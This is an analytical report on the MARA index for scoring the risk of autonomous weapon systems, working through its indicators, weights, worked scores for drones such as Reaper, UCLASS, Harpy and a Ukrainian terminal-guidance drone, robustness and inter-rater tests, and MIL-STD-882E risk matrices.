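The armament indicators include kill cycles, the number of shots multiplied by their probability of success. Most scores require twice as many kills as the score below: 2 to 3 kills score 2, 4 to 7 score 3, and 8 to 15 score 4. The kill radius is only a rough guide to a warhead's effects, but it gives some idea of how much harm a targeting error would do.

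The researchers count a weapon's sensors and describe what the machine can do with the information. They would have preferred to score the quality of its hardware and software directly, but the designs are too different to compare and most of the data is secret.

Exposure covers hacking and manipulation, not physical attack. An enemy who takes over a weapon could turn it on the side that deployed it, and one who feeds it false information could make it attack civilians. If a weapon has several communication links, the assessor scores each one but enters only the highest score.

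Human control is the only group with a single indicator. The authors suggested adding a second, "debugging", which would count the hours of testing before a weapon enters service. A million hours would score 1 and no systematic testing would score 10. Hours alone would be a poor measure, however, because a complex machine needs far more testing than a simple one. The authors left the indicator out of the formula.

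### The scales that count double

Three of the indicators have extra weight in the formula because the authors consider them the most important for autonomy. Human control has these ten steps:

| VH | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A human pilots the machine from a remote cockpit |
| 2 | A human steers with a joystick, or a keyboard and mouse, and software assists |
| 3 | A human clicks on the lines along which the machine should move |
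| 4 | A human clicks on the areas in which it should move |
| 5 | The machine recognises targets; a human chooses, prioritises and attacks them |
| 6 | The machine recognises and chooses targets; a human prioritises and attacks them |
| 7 | The machine recognises, chooses and prioritises targets; a human attacks them |
| 8 | The machine does all of this; a human can veto |
| 9 | A human can only abort the whole mission |
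| 10 | No human control |

The first four steps concern steering, and the next four give the machine targeting tasks one at a time. The machine first attacks without approval at step 8, and the step is the same whether the operator has two seconds or two minutes to object. MARA uses none of the measurements on the patrol robot's score sheet, such as workload or the share of planted errors an operator catches.

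The scales for navigation and target discrimination describe the machine's abilities:

| Step | Navigation (VIP3) | Target discrimination (VIP4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can turn but not move | Attacks indiscriminately |
| 2 | Can turn and move | Attacks only what a human has marked, by laser or coordinates |
| 3 | Can safeguard its movement | Finds sources of radar, heat or movement |
| 4 | Recognises and avoids obstacles | Tells friend from foe |
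| 5 | Plans its own route | Recognises basic classes of object |
| 6 | Follows added rules, like a self-driving car in traffic | Classifies objects in detail |
| 7 | Classifies obstacles and adapts its behaviour | Does so even when they are camouflaged |
| 8 | Distinguishes objects and living beings around it | Identifies targets by their behaviour |
| 9 | Learns new rules for itself | Also ranks them for tactical value |
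| 10 | Makes strategic decisions from complex intentions | Also ranks them for strategic value |

Target discrimination is also a rough measure of artificial intelligence. A crude weapon needs coordinates or a laser spot, while a very advanced one could carry out an order as vague as "destroy the targets that matter to this mission". The index counts better discrimination as added risk because a machine that can take vaguer orders leaves less for a human to specify. A lawyer may find this strange, since it means a weapon gains risk points for telling soldiers from civilians.

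### The formula

To calculate the score, the assessor adds up all fourteen indicators, then adds the three important ones again, multiplied by a weight *n*:

**MARA = VP + VA + VH + VIP + VE + *n* × (VH + VIP3 + VIP4)**

Each group symbol stands for the sum of the indicators in that group. The fourteen indicators, each worth at most 10 points, give at most 140, and the last term adds at most 30 for each unit of *n*. The maximum is therefore 170 when *n* is 1 and 200 when *n* is 2. Dividing a weapon's score by the maximum gives a percentage, which lets assessors who choose different weights compare their results.

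Dickow and colleagues recommend setting *n* to 1, which makes the three indicators count double. This raises their share of the maximum score from 21 per cent to 35 per cent, or 60 of 170 points, with the other eleven indicators making up the rest.

### Reaper and UCLASS, line by line

Comparing an aircraft in service with a possible successor shows most clearly how the formula works. UCLASS was a US Navy programme for an unmanned aircraft that would fly surveillance and strike missions from carriers. The authors used the name for a more ambitious, stealthy combat drone that could fight other aircraft and find its own targets from fairly abstract orders. Their version was an extrapolation. The Navy had tested some of the abilities, including carrier landing and in-flight refuelling, on the X-47B demonstrator, but no such weapon existed.

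| Indicator | Reaper | UCLASS |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 7 (1,000–5,500 km) | 8 (over 5,500 km) |
| Running time | 4 (1–24 hours) | 4 (1–24 hours) |
| Speed | 6 (200–800 km/h) | 7 (801 km/h to the speed of sound) |
| Weapon range | 4 (1–10 km) | 5 (10–500 km) |
| Kill radius | 6 (50 m) | 6 (50 m) |
| Kill cycles | 3 (4–7) | 3 (4–7) |
| Human control (VH) | 2 (joystick and assisting software) | 8 (human veto only) |
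| Sensor coverage | 5 (half the sphere) | 9 (nine-tenths) |
| Kinds of sensor | 4 | 6 |
| Navigation (VIP3) | 3 (safeguards its movement) | 7 (classifies obstacles and adapts) |
| Target discrimination (VIP4) | 2 (marked targets only) | 5 (basic classes of object) |
| Link distance | 10 (satellite) | 10 (satellite) |
| Signal spread | 4 (strongly directional) | 8 (a hemisphere) |
| Encryption | 5 (tactical) | 1 (strategic) |
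| **Sum of indicators** | **65** | **87** |
| Extra weight: VH + VIP3 + VIP4 | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 |
| **MARA score** | **72** | **107** |
| Share of 170 | 42.4% | 62.9% |

UCLASS scores 35 points more than Reaper. Human control, navigation and target discrimination account for 26 of those points (13 before weighting). Better sensors add six, and longer range, higher speed and longer-range weapons add three in total. Exposure adds nothing, because UCLASS's stronger encryption cancels out its wider signal. The two aircraft are physically quite similar on these scales, and nearly all the difference comes from their software.

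The Reaper column describes a real aircraft, although some entries are estimates and one looks wrong, since a 30-hour endurance belongs at step 5. The UCLASS column describes what the authors expected such an aircraft to do. The 26 points are therefore a good illustration of how MARA responds to autonomy, but not a measurement of any weapon.

### All eleven results

The authors scored eleven cases, including UCLASS and a robot insect they invented that would slip into a bunker and poison one person. They scored the insect alone and in a swarm of fifty. They also included a landmine and the Eurofighter, a fighter aircraft with a pilot on board, to see whether the index gave sensible results for weapons outside the debate. The table shows the subtotal for each group.

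| Weapon | VP | VA | VH | VIP | VE | Extra weight | Score | % of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS | 19 | 14 | 8 | 27 | 19 | 20 | 107 | 62.9 |
| Robot insect, swarm of 50 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 31 | 19 | 25 | 101 | 59.4 |
| Robot insect | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 19 | 23 | 90 | 52.9 |
| Eurofighter | 19 | 15 | 1 | 18 | 23 | 7 | 83 | 48.8 |
| CARACaS boats, swarm of 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 81 | 47.6 |
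| Harpy | 13 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 80 | 47.1 |
| Reaper | 17 | 13 | 2 | 14 | 19 | 7 | 72 | 42.4 |
| Guardium | 13 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 10 | 70 | 41.2 |
| CARACaS boat | 12 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 18 | 11 | 66 | 38.8 |
| Phalanx | 12 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 61 | 35.9 |
| Antipersonnel mine | 12 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 42 | 24.7 |

The MARA index ranks Harpy, Reaper and Phalanx in an order that none of the five autonomy scales produced. Harpy scores well above Phalanx even though both have a 9 for human control. Phalanx stays on its ship, fires a short-range gun and has no radio link to hack, while Harpy can travel 500 kilometres to its target. Step 10 for human control would fit Harpy better, because nobody can recall the munition, but this would raise its score to only 82, or 48.2 per cent.

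Reaper scores 11 points more than Phalanx, though a crew chooses all of Reaper's targets and Phalanx chooses its own. Reaper's range, speed, missiles and satellite link more than offset this difference. This follows from the paper's definition of risk. Readers who want to know only which weapon decides for itself can find this in the VH column.

The landmine ranks last despite having the highest score for lost human control. It doesn't move, has one sensor, can explode only once, and scores 0 for exposure because it has no data link. Dickow and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't make the mine harmless, and that international law bans it for good reasons.

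*Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) appeared two months after the MARA paper and shares an author with it. Alwardt and Krüger rated weapons on human control, "system intelligence" and the complexity of the surroundings, and plotted the ratings on three axes without adding them up. They suggested that weapons in some parts of the plot might raise legal problems, for example an unintelligent weapon that acts on its own among civilians. A mine's low intelligence therefore counts against it in this scheme, whereas in MARA it lowers the score.

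The Eurofighter comes fourth, ahead of every unmanned weapon then in service. The authors call its score synthetic, meaning that it has no significance for the debate, because a pilot controls the aircraft from inside. They still conclude from it that many crewed weapons already contain much autonomous technology. If the pilot were removed and a human kept only a veto, VH would rise from 1 to 8 and the aircraft would score 97, or 57.1 per cent, even with no improvement in its software.

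The authors argue that the ranking matches what one would expect from each weapon's technical sophistication, and that this shows the approach gives plausible results. This is a reasonable first check but not a demanding one, because the same people chose the indicators, estimated the values and judged whether the outcome looked right.

### Why a swarm scores higher than one machine

A swarm of ten CARACaS boats scores 81, compared with 66 for a single boat. The swarm is assumed to coordinate itself, so its VH score is 8 instead of 4 and its navigation score is 6 instead of 4. Both indicators count double, so these changes add 12 points. Kill cycles add three more. The remaining changes, to the link distance and the kill radius, cancel out.

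The swarm of fifty insects scores 11 points more than a single insect, mostly because there are more of them. Fifty insects can kill fifty people, which adds five points. Better sensor coverage adds two, and slightly better navigation and target discrimination together add four. The human-control score doesn't change, since a single insect already has a 9, close to the top of the scale.

Because each kill-cycle step is double the last, having ten times as many boats raises the score by only three points, or 1.8 percentage points. If one operator still steered and aimed each of the ten boats, the swarm would score only slightly higher than a single boat. For the boats, the authors' claim that swarms are riskier therefore depends on assuming that people lose control of them.

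### The 50 per cent threshold

A threshold is the score at which a stated consequence follows. Dickow and colleagues suggest a threshold of 50 per cent, or 85 of the 170 points (their text mistakenly gives 90). A weapon scoring that much or more would deserve a closer look to see whether regulation is prudent. They call the figure as simple as it is arbitrary, and offer it only as a starting point until many more weapons have been scored.

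The MARA paper treats a threshold of 50 per cent as plausible because only UCLASS, the robot insect and the insect swarm reached it, and nobody had fielded any of them. That result was consistent with the belief, held by most people in the debate in 2015, that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

This only weakly supports setting the threshold at 50 per cent specifically. The Eurofighter scored 83 and the single insect 90, so any threshold from 84 to 90 points would have picked out the same three cases. The belief also depends on how "autonomous weapon system" is defined, since Harpy is one in the usual sense but falls five points short. The threshold makes more sense if its purpose is to find weapons that are both highly autonomous and militarily powerful, because Harpy is highly autonomous but has only one modest warhead.

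The authors acknowledge that eleven cases were too few for firm conclusions. They invite other researchers and officials to enter their own data and score other weapons.

### Scoring a terminal-guidance drone

The Ukrainian drones in the earlier evidence file are a good candidate, but that file lacks the model name and information on who selected the target. DroneXL (2026) fills some of these gaps by describing a specific model, the Kolibri 10 Advance, a small strike drone that a pilot flies using its camera feed. The Ukrainian company TAF Industries builds the airframe, and another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies the TFL-1 guidance module. By July 2026, Ukraine's forces could order the drone through state procurement.

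The operator finds a target and marks it from up to 1,000 metres away. The drone locks on and finishes the attack by itself, even if it loses all contact with the operator. The entry for target selection can therefore change from "unknown" to "claimed", with the operator listed as the one who selects the target. The file still lacks information on what happens if the drone loses its target, and whether the operator can call off the attack while the link is working.

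Ukraine's Arms Monitor also describes a cruise mode, which keeps a jammed drone on course until the operator regains control. RBC-Ukraine lists a neural-network mode for armoured targets. The name does not make clear whether the software only follows a marked tank more reliably or can also recognise tanks on its own.

Several values have to come from similar drones. TAF Industries based an interceptor, the TAF-I10, on the Kolibri, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian TAF Industries Develops Night Interceptor Drone Based on the Kolibri UAV*. RazomUA's *TAF-I10* lists a flight time of up to 25 minutes and an encrypted control link for the interceptor. The best available speed figure is 149 kilometres an hour, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian UD-10 drone system codified for armed forces use* (2025) reports for a comparable drone.

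In the table, "known" means that a published account of the Kolibri supports the value, but these accounts rely on the companies' claims. When another manufacturer adopted the TFL-1, Defence Matters found no published independent test data.

| Indicator | Value | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 | 15–30 km, or over 40 km at most | Known |
| Running time | 3 | Up to 25 minutes for the related interceptor | Assumed |
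| Speed | 5 | 149 km/h for a comparable drone | Assumed |
| Weapon range | 5 | Same as the drone's own range, as for Harpy | Assumed |
| Kill radius | 3 | About 5 m, for a warhead of 1–4 kg | Assumed |
| Kill cycles | 1 | One drone makes one attack | Known |
| Human control (VH) | 2 | A pilot steers and picks the target; software assists | Assumed |
| Sensor coverage | 2 | One forward-facing camera | Assumed |
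| Kinds of sensor | 1 | A camera | Assumed |
| Navigation (VIP3) | 3 | Holds a course and follows a moving target | Assumed |
| Target discrimination (VIP4) | 2 | Attacks what the operator has marked | Known |
| Link distance | 6 | Radio control over 5–50 km | Assumed |
| Signal spread | 10 | An antenna that transmits in all directions | Assumed |
| Encryption | 5 | Encrypted control link on the related interceptor | Assumed |

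The fourteen values add up to 53. The extra weight adds 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which gives a score of 60, or 35.3 per cent. That is one point below Phalanx. Eleven of the fourteen values are assumed, so the result illustrates how MARA works and is not a rating of the Kolibri.

Human control is the hardest indicator to score. On MARA's scale, the machine takes over targeting in a fixed order, beginning with recognition and ending with the attack. The Kolibri reverses this order, because the human recognises and chooses the target and the machine carries out the attack. A score of 2 treats the guidance as one more assisting system, much as in MARA's scoring of Reaper. But if jamming cuts the link after lock-on, nobody can stop the drone, and a score of 10 would be just as defensible for the last kilometre. That would raise the total to 76, or 44.7 per cent. MARA has no indicator for this final stretch,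 which takes roughly 24 to 45 seconds at speeds of 80 to 149 kilometres an hour.

The Fourth Law plans to move on from terminal guidance to "autonomous search and destroy". If a software update let the same drone look for vehicles and attack them with no human involved, VH would be 10 and target discrimination 5. With nothing else changed, the score would be 82, or 48.2 per cent, just above Harpy but still below the threshold for a closer look. Sending its video unencrypted as well would raise the drone's encryption score from 5 to 10 and its total to 87, or 51.2 per cent, which is above the threshold.

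## Testing whether an index measures what it claims

In the last example, a software update that let a drone hunt by itself did not take it past MARA's threshold, but unencrypted video did. A reader who saw only the total would probably misunderstand why the drone needed a closer look. Before anyone relies on an index, an assessor should test how much its results depend on the arithmetic, weights and scales, whether other assessors reach the same values, and whether high scores correlate with actual harm. Dickow and colleagues published all 154 values for their eleven cases, so assessors can run many of these tests in a spreadsheet.

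### Recalculating the published scores

MARA's summary mentions fifteen indicators, but its formula has fourteen. The fifteenth was probably "debugging", a measure of testing hours that the authors described but left out. Counting it would also explain their error in the 50 per cent threshold, which they put at 90 points when *n* is 1 and 105 when *n* is 2. Those are half the maximum scores for fifteen indicators, 180 and 210. With fourteen, the correct figures are 85 and 100.

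None of the eleven cases scores between 85 and 89, so the mistake doesn't affect the published results. It would affect the drone with unencrypted video, which has 87 points and passes one version of the threshold but not the other.

The paper also contains smaller errors. One table gives the landmine 27.71 per cent, but 42 ÷ 170 is 24.7 per cent, the figure shown in the paper's chart. The single CARACaS boat has 66 points in the overview and 65 in the detailed comparison, because its kill radius is scored 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Later publications can repeat such errors. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl, 2020), a report by the German parliament's technology-assessment office, calls MARA a much more elaborate attempt than earlier scales and repeats the figure of fifteen indicators.

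An assessor should also compare each value with the description of the weapon. Guardium can drive for 103 hours, which is step 6 on the scale for running time, but it received a 4. Harpy received a 3, which means 10 to 60 minutes, although it needs more than two and a half hours to fly its full range. Correcting these entries and Reaper's endurance would raise Guardium from 70 to 72, Harpy from 80 to 81 and Reaper from 72 to 73. No weapon would cross the threshold, but Harpy would tie with the swarm of boats. Differences of one or two points between weapons are therefore too small to be meaningful.

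The scales have overlaps and gaps. A weapon with 32 kill cycles fits both step 5 and step 6, and a data link that an enemy can attack from 150 kilometres away fits no step.

### Changing the weights

The formula gives human control, navigation and target discrimination an extra weight *n*. The recommended value is 1, but any higher whole number is allowed. Setting *n* to 0 is outside this range but shows what the formula does without the extra weight. The table gives each score as a percentage of the maximum for that value of *n*.

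| Weapon | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS | 62.1 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Robot insect, swarm | 54.3 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| Robot insect | 47.9 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 59.1 |
| Eurofighter | 54.3 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| CARACaS boats, swarm | 45.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Harpy | 46.4 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| Reaper | 46.4 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 37.4 |
| Phalanx | 34.3 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 37.8 |

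Without the extra weight, the single robot insect falls below the threshold, and the Eurofighter crosses it with 76 of 140 points despite having a pilot on board. At *n* = 3, the swarm of boats reaches exactly 50 per cent (115 of 230 points). The insect swarm also overtakes UCLASS, and Phalanx moves just ahead of Reaper.

Harpy stays five points below the threshold, however large *n* becomes. Its values for the three weighted indicators add up to 15, half of their maximum, so raising *n* by one adds 15 points to both Harpy's score and the threshold.

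The formula also contains weights that *n* doesn't show. A group with more indicators can contribute more points, as the authors acknowledge. Exposure to hacking has three indicators and can add up to 30 points, while human control has one, which counts double and can add up to 20. This balance is strange for an index meant to help people decide when a weapon is too autonomous.

One way to test the effect is to average the indicators within each of the five groups, give every group the same weight and drop the extra term. Harpy, which has been in service for decades, then rises to 53.3 per cent and the swarm of boats to 50.5 per cent, so both cross the threshold. This version is as easy to defend as the published one, though not necessarily better, because human control then makes up a fifth of the score and is based on a single estimate.

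### Moving the zero point

A MARA percentage is the score divided by 170. Every indicator starts at 1, so the lowest regular score is 17, which gives 10 per cent rather than 0. Only the landmine has values below 1, because it is given zeros for exposure even though MARA's scales don't include 0.

OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a common solution called min-max rescaling. The assessor subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. The handbook takes the minimum and maximum from the cases in the data, but using the ends of MARA's scale keeps existing scores the same when somebody adds a new weapon:

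**Rescaled score = (MARA − 17) ÷ (170 − 17)**

The robot insect's 90 points then convert to 47.7 per cent (73 ÷ 153) instead of 52.9, which puts it below the 50 per cent threshold. UCLASS falls to 58.8 per cent and the insect swarm to 54.9, so both stay above it. The ranking can't change, because the same formula applies to every weapon, but the threshold rises from 85 points to 93.5. A rule that uses such a threshold should therefore state it in points and name the version of the formula.

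### Adding unequal steps

Adding scores makes sense only if the steps are comparable. The paper calls its scales cardinal, which means that each step represents the same amount. For human control, only the order is clear, which makes the scale ordinal. Step 8, where a human can only veto an attack, leaves people less control than step 7, where a human carries it out. But nobody has shown that this loss is as large as the one between steps 2 and 3, where an operator stops using a joystick and starts clicking on lines.

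The numbers on an ordinal scale indicate only order, so an assessor can replace them with any others in the same order without losing information. If step 8 counted as 7.25, it would still fall between steps 7 and 9, but the swarm of boats would lose 1.5 points and drop to 79.5, behind Harpy's 80, even though neither weapon had changed.

Steps on different scales are even harder to compare. Raising kill cycles from 3 to 4 roughly doubles the number of people or objects a weapon can destroy, while raising the sensor score from 3 to 4 adds one kind of sensor, yet each adds one point. The OECD handbook's advice on converting indicators to a common scale is headed "Avoid adding up apples and oranges". The handbook also warns that sorting cases into categories discards a lot of information about how much they differ.

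This objection weakens some comparisons more than others. UCLASS equals or exceeds Reaper on thirteen of the fourteen indicators, all except encryption, so its lead hardly depends on the size of the steps. Harpy scores higher than the swarm of boats on six indicators and lower on four, so their order depends heavily on step size. An assessor can check this by counting the indicators on which each system scores higher, without adding up the scores.

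### A Reaper that nobody controls

Adding indicators also allows compensation, in which a low value on one indicator cancels a high value on another. To test how far this goes, imagine a Reaper with no data link and no human control at all. Its human-control score rises from 2 to 10, which adds 16 points because the indicator counts double. Its exposure to hacking falls, because there is no longer a link to hack. Reaper's three exposure values were 10, 4 and 5, or 19 in total, and the new total depends on how the assessor scores a missing link:

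| Scoring of the missing link | Exposure | MARA score | % of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all three indicators | 3 | 72 | 42.4 |
| Zeros, as for the landmine | 0 | 69 | 40.6 |
| 1, 1 and 10, as for Phalanx | 12 | 81 | 47.6 |

If the three values are all ones, the uncontrolled aircraft gets the same score as the crewed one, and if they are zeros, it scores as safer. It scores as riskier with Phalanx's values, but only because Phalanx's encryption score of 10 counts the absence of encryption as a danger even where there is no radio signal to encrypt.

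Removing the link prevents an enemy from taking over the aircraft, but it also prevents the owners from stopping it. The formula treats the gain in security and the loss of control as interchangeable.

A defender of MARA could fairly reply that this aircraft couldn't work. A Reaper without a crew would need better software to find its way and choose targets, which would raise its scores for navigation and target discrimination. If it had UCLASS's values for both, it would gain 14 points. The three totals would become 86, 83 and 95, two of which would pass the threshold.

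The reply works less well for a cruder weapon. A Reaper that hunted radars as Harpy does would need only Harpy's values, a 3 for each, which add 2 points. Its score would be 74, 71 or 83, all below the threshold. A Reaper that attacked without human control would therefore reach MARA's threshold only if its software were sophisticated, although many people would worry more about one that could barely tell its targets apart.

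### A product and a veto rule

Multiplying indicators is the usual alternative to adding them, but multiplying all fourteen would make this problem worse. Small numbers have a strong effect on a product, and in MARA small numbers mean low risk. If human control, navigation and target discrimination each counted twice, giving the Reaper full autonomy would multiply the product by 25. Replacing its exposure values of 10, 4 and 5 with ones would divide the product by 200. Together, these changes would reduce the product to an eighth of its original value, or to 0 if the exposure values were zeros instead of ones.

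A smaller product works better. An assessor could multiply just the two main parts of the authors' definition of risk, lost human control and military potential:

**Product = (VH ÷ 10) × ((VP + VA) ÷ 60)**

The crewed Reaper scores 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. Without human control, it scores 1 × 0.5, or 0.50, no matter how the assessor treats the missing link.

Under a veto rule, one value is enough to trigger a review, regardless of the others. For example, every weapon with a human-control score of 9 or 10 could be reviewed, whatever its total.

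| Case | MARA score | Product | Does the veto rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper with a crew | 72 | 0.10 | No |
| Reaper without a link or human control | 69–81 | 0.50 | Yes |
| UCLASS | 107 | 0.44 | No |
| Harpy | 80 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Phalanx | 61 | 0.27 | Yes |
| CARACaS boats, swarm | 81 | 0.27 | No |
| Antipersonnel mine | 42 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Robot insect | 90 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Eurofighter | 83 | 0.06 | No |

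The product ranks the uncontrolled Reaper first and the piloted Eurofighter last, which fits the paper's definition of risk better than the paper's formula does. But multiplying ordinal steps is no easier to justify than adding them. The product also ranks the robot insect, an assassination weapon, below Phalanx, because Phalanx can run for much longer, shoots farther and can destroy more than one target.

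The veto rule needs only the order of the steps, so it avoids the problem with ordinal scales. However, it puts Phalanx in the same class as Harpy and mines. It also does not flag UCLASS, because the operator keeps a veto. A manufacturer could evade the rule by adding a veto that operators have too little time to use. Combining the rule with the published threshold would flag UCLASS, but Phalanx would still need an exception.

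### What the total follows

If MARA measured the loss of human control, weapons with less control would tend to have higher totals. Across the eleven cases, the correlation between the human-control score and the total is only 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the information-processing subtotal and the total is 0.92.

Part of the explanation is that the weapons with the least human control, such as the mine and the robot insect, tend to have little range or firepower, which lowers their scores in the other groups, while the piloted Eurofighter has a lot of both. Without the two test cases, the mine and the Eurofighter, the correlation with human control rises to 0.48, and the correlation with information processing stays at 0.90.

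These figures describe the eleven cases and shouldn't be generalized to other weapons. Each subtotal is part of the total, which raises the correlation between them. The OECD handbook advises against statistical analysis of an index's structure when there are few cases relative to indicators, and MARA has fewer cases than indicators. Still, the pattern is consistent with the authors' remark that the ranking matches the weapons' technical sophistication, which may be the best short description of what the total measures.

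### Whether two assessors agree

An index is of little use to negotiators if each government's experts get a different score from the same evidence. To test this, the assessor gives two or more people the same evidence file, has them score the weapon separately, and records their scores before they discuss them. Dickow and colleagues' expert discussions may have improved MARA's values, but they left no record of how far the experts disagreed at first. No such test of MARA appears to have been published since.

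The comparison has to cover individual entries because assessors can disagree on several of them and still reach similar totals. A second assessor might give Harpy a 10 for human control, since nobody can recall it, and a 4 for running time. They might also lower its weapon range score from 5 to 1, because Harpy has to hit a target to damage it. These three changes would make the total 79, one point below the published score.

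Some agreement also arises by chance. If two assessors each place 90 per cent of weapons below the threshold, they would agree on 82 per cent of them even if they chose at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If these assessors agreed on 90 per cent of the weapons, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance. For the ten-step scales, weighted kappa treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a five-step one.

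Even small disagreements matter near the threshold. Suppose an assessor's values typically differ from the published ones by about one step, up or down, independently for each indicator. The total would typically differ by about 4.8 points, the square root of 11 + (3 × 4), because eleven indicators count once and three count double. Harpy is five points short, so it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of crossing the threshold on a second assessment.

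Agreement between assessors wouldn't prove that their values were right, because two assessors who rely on the same brochure will probably make the same mistakes. The OECD handbook describes missing data where the value itself affects whether anyone reports it, as when people with high incomes decline to state them. No statistical test can detect this. Military secrecy probably has a similar effect, because an army has most reason to hide its most advanced targeting software. Grünwald and Kehl find it hard to imagine states letting outsiders inspect that software. Assessors may therefore agree on low values for weapons that should score high.

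### Comparing scores with harm

An index is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. To test whether MARA predicts harm, assessors would score many weapons before deployment. Researchers would then check whether weapons with higher scores had more accidents and unlawful attacks per thousand missions. They need rates rather than totals because a weapon that flies every day will have more accidents than one that stays in storage. They should also test whether a simpler predictor, such as the size of the warhead, predicts harm equally well, in which case the other thirteen indicators would add nothing to the prediction.

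Accidents and unlawful harm need separate tests. An index of technical features might predict accidents, such as a drone crashing into a village because of a software fault, but be useless for predicting unlawful harm, such as a crew deliberately bombing a hospital with an aircraft that works perfectly.

How a weapon is used complicates both tests. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a response to critics who call such weapons too unreliable, argues that reliability is a complex measure that depends heavily on context and the user. The same drone could have very different accident rates in two armies. Researchers would have to compare weapons in similar operations or score each use separately, which MARA's standard entries don't do.

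Some kinds of autonomy may not add to the risk. Conn and colleagues point out that knowing a system is autonomous doesn't show whether it is problematic. Most people accept software that plans a robot's path, while software that uses facial recognition to find human targets is deeply controversial. Yet MARA gives UCLASS eight more points than Reaper for navigation alone, almost a quarter of the difference between their scores.

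No published study appears to compare MARA scores with accidents or unlawful harm, and the eleven cases would be far too few for such a comparison. At most six had a service record in 2015, and with six weapons, even a seemingly strong rank correlation of 0.77 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The mine comes closest to a case with a known outcome, since its effects on civilians led many states to ban it. Its last place would therefore be a clear failure if the ranking were meant to predict harm, but the paper doesn't present it as a prediction.

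MARA's definition of risk also includes possible effects on international stability, which are no easier to test. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019) reported that there were no published empirical studies of whether autonomous weapons make armed forces more willing to use force. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether a weapon that scores 107 points is more destabilising than one that scores 72.

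### The authors' defence

Dickow and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They call their scores disputable and warn readers not to misunderstand the precision of the numbers. For now, they see MARA mainly as a framework for comparing existing, future or imaginary weapons. They think its main advantage is that it makes these comparisons systematic and transparent.

MARA's transparency is a good defence of the method. In a later publication, the OECD warns that people often misinterpret composite indexes because they can't see how the numbers were produced. MARA's readers can see every value, so they can discover that Harpy's position depends on the weights or that a missing data link has two different scores. Critics could have checked much less if a group of experts had simply declared UCLASS riskier than Reaper.

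But transparency doesn't justify a threshold. Comparing two generations of aircraft requires only consistent scoring, whereas a threshold has to separate weapons that need closer review from those that don't. The authors do more than compare weapons when they suggest a threshold of 50 per cent, and when they describe the eventual limit as the point where a weapon is "too risky to be used".

Two of the five authors, Dahlmann and Dickow, later expressed doubts about grading autonomy at all. They wrote in 2019 that what matters is the functions in which a machine supports or replaces a person, not the degree of autonomy. They called it "completely unclear" how anyone could define the individual degrees.

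Anyone who still wants a MARA total can print the fourteen values beside it, along with the range of totals that other reasonable methods produce. Harpy's entry would then show 47 per cent, with a range of 41 to 53 per cent depending on the rescaling and the weights.

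## Rating risk with matrices and tiers

Safety engineers rate each possible accident with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk class to each combination of severity and likelihood. These classes would help a safety board decide whether the patrol robot may work on the airfield, whereas a MARA total would be of little use. More recently, researchers and retired generals have proposed similar ratings to help governments decide which weapons to accept.

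### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E

The US armed forces take their matrix from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard deals with mishaps, events that unintentionally cause death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. These include a patrol robot shooting a mechanic because of a software fault, but not one shooting an armed intruder on command.

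The assessor first places the possible mishap in one of four severity classes. A mishap needs to meet only one of a class's criteria to belong in it. The full definitions also cover environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
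| Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

The assessor then estimates how probable the mishap is and reads the risk from the matrix:

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
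| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. A programme can't reach it through training, warnings or protective equipment.

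The ranges come from an example in an appendix, and they mean little without a stated exposure, such as one robot's working life or 1,000 flight hours. Suppose engineers estimate that each patrol robot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a friendly soldier by mistake during its working life. The mishap is catastrophic and remote, so the risk is Serious. If the army buys 150 robots and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one kills a friendly soldier is about 7 per cent. Over the whole fleet, the mishap is probable and the risk is High. The standard requires programmes to record their numerical definitions of probability, and a board would be wise to ask for the risk ratings of both the single robot and the fleet.

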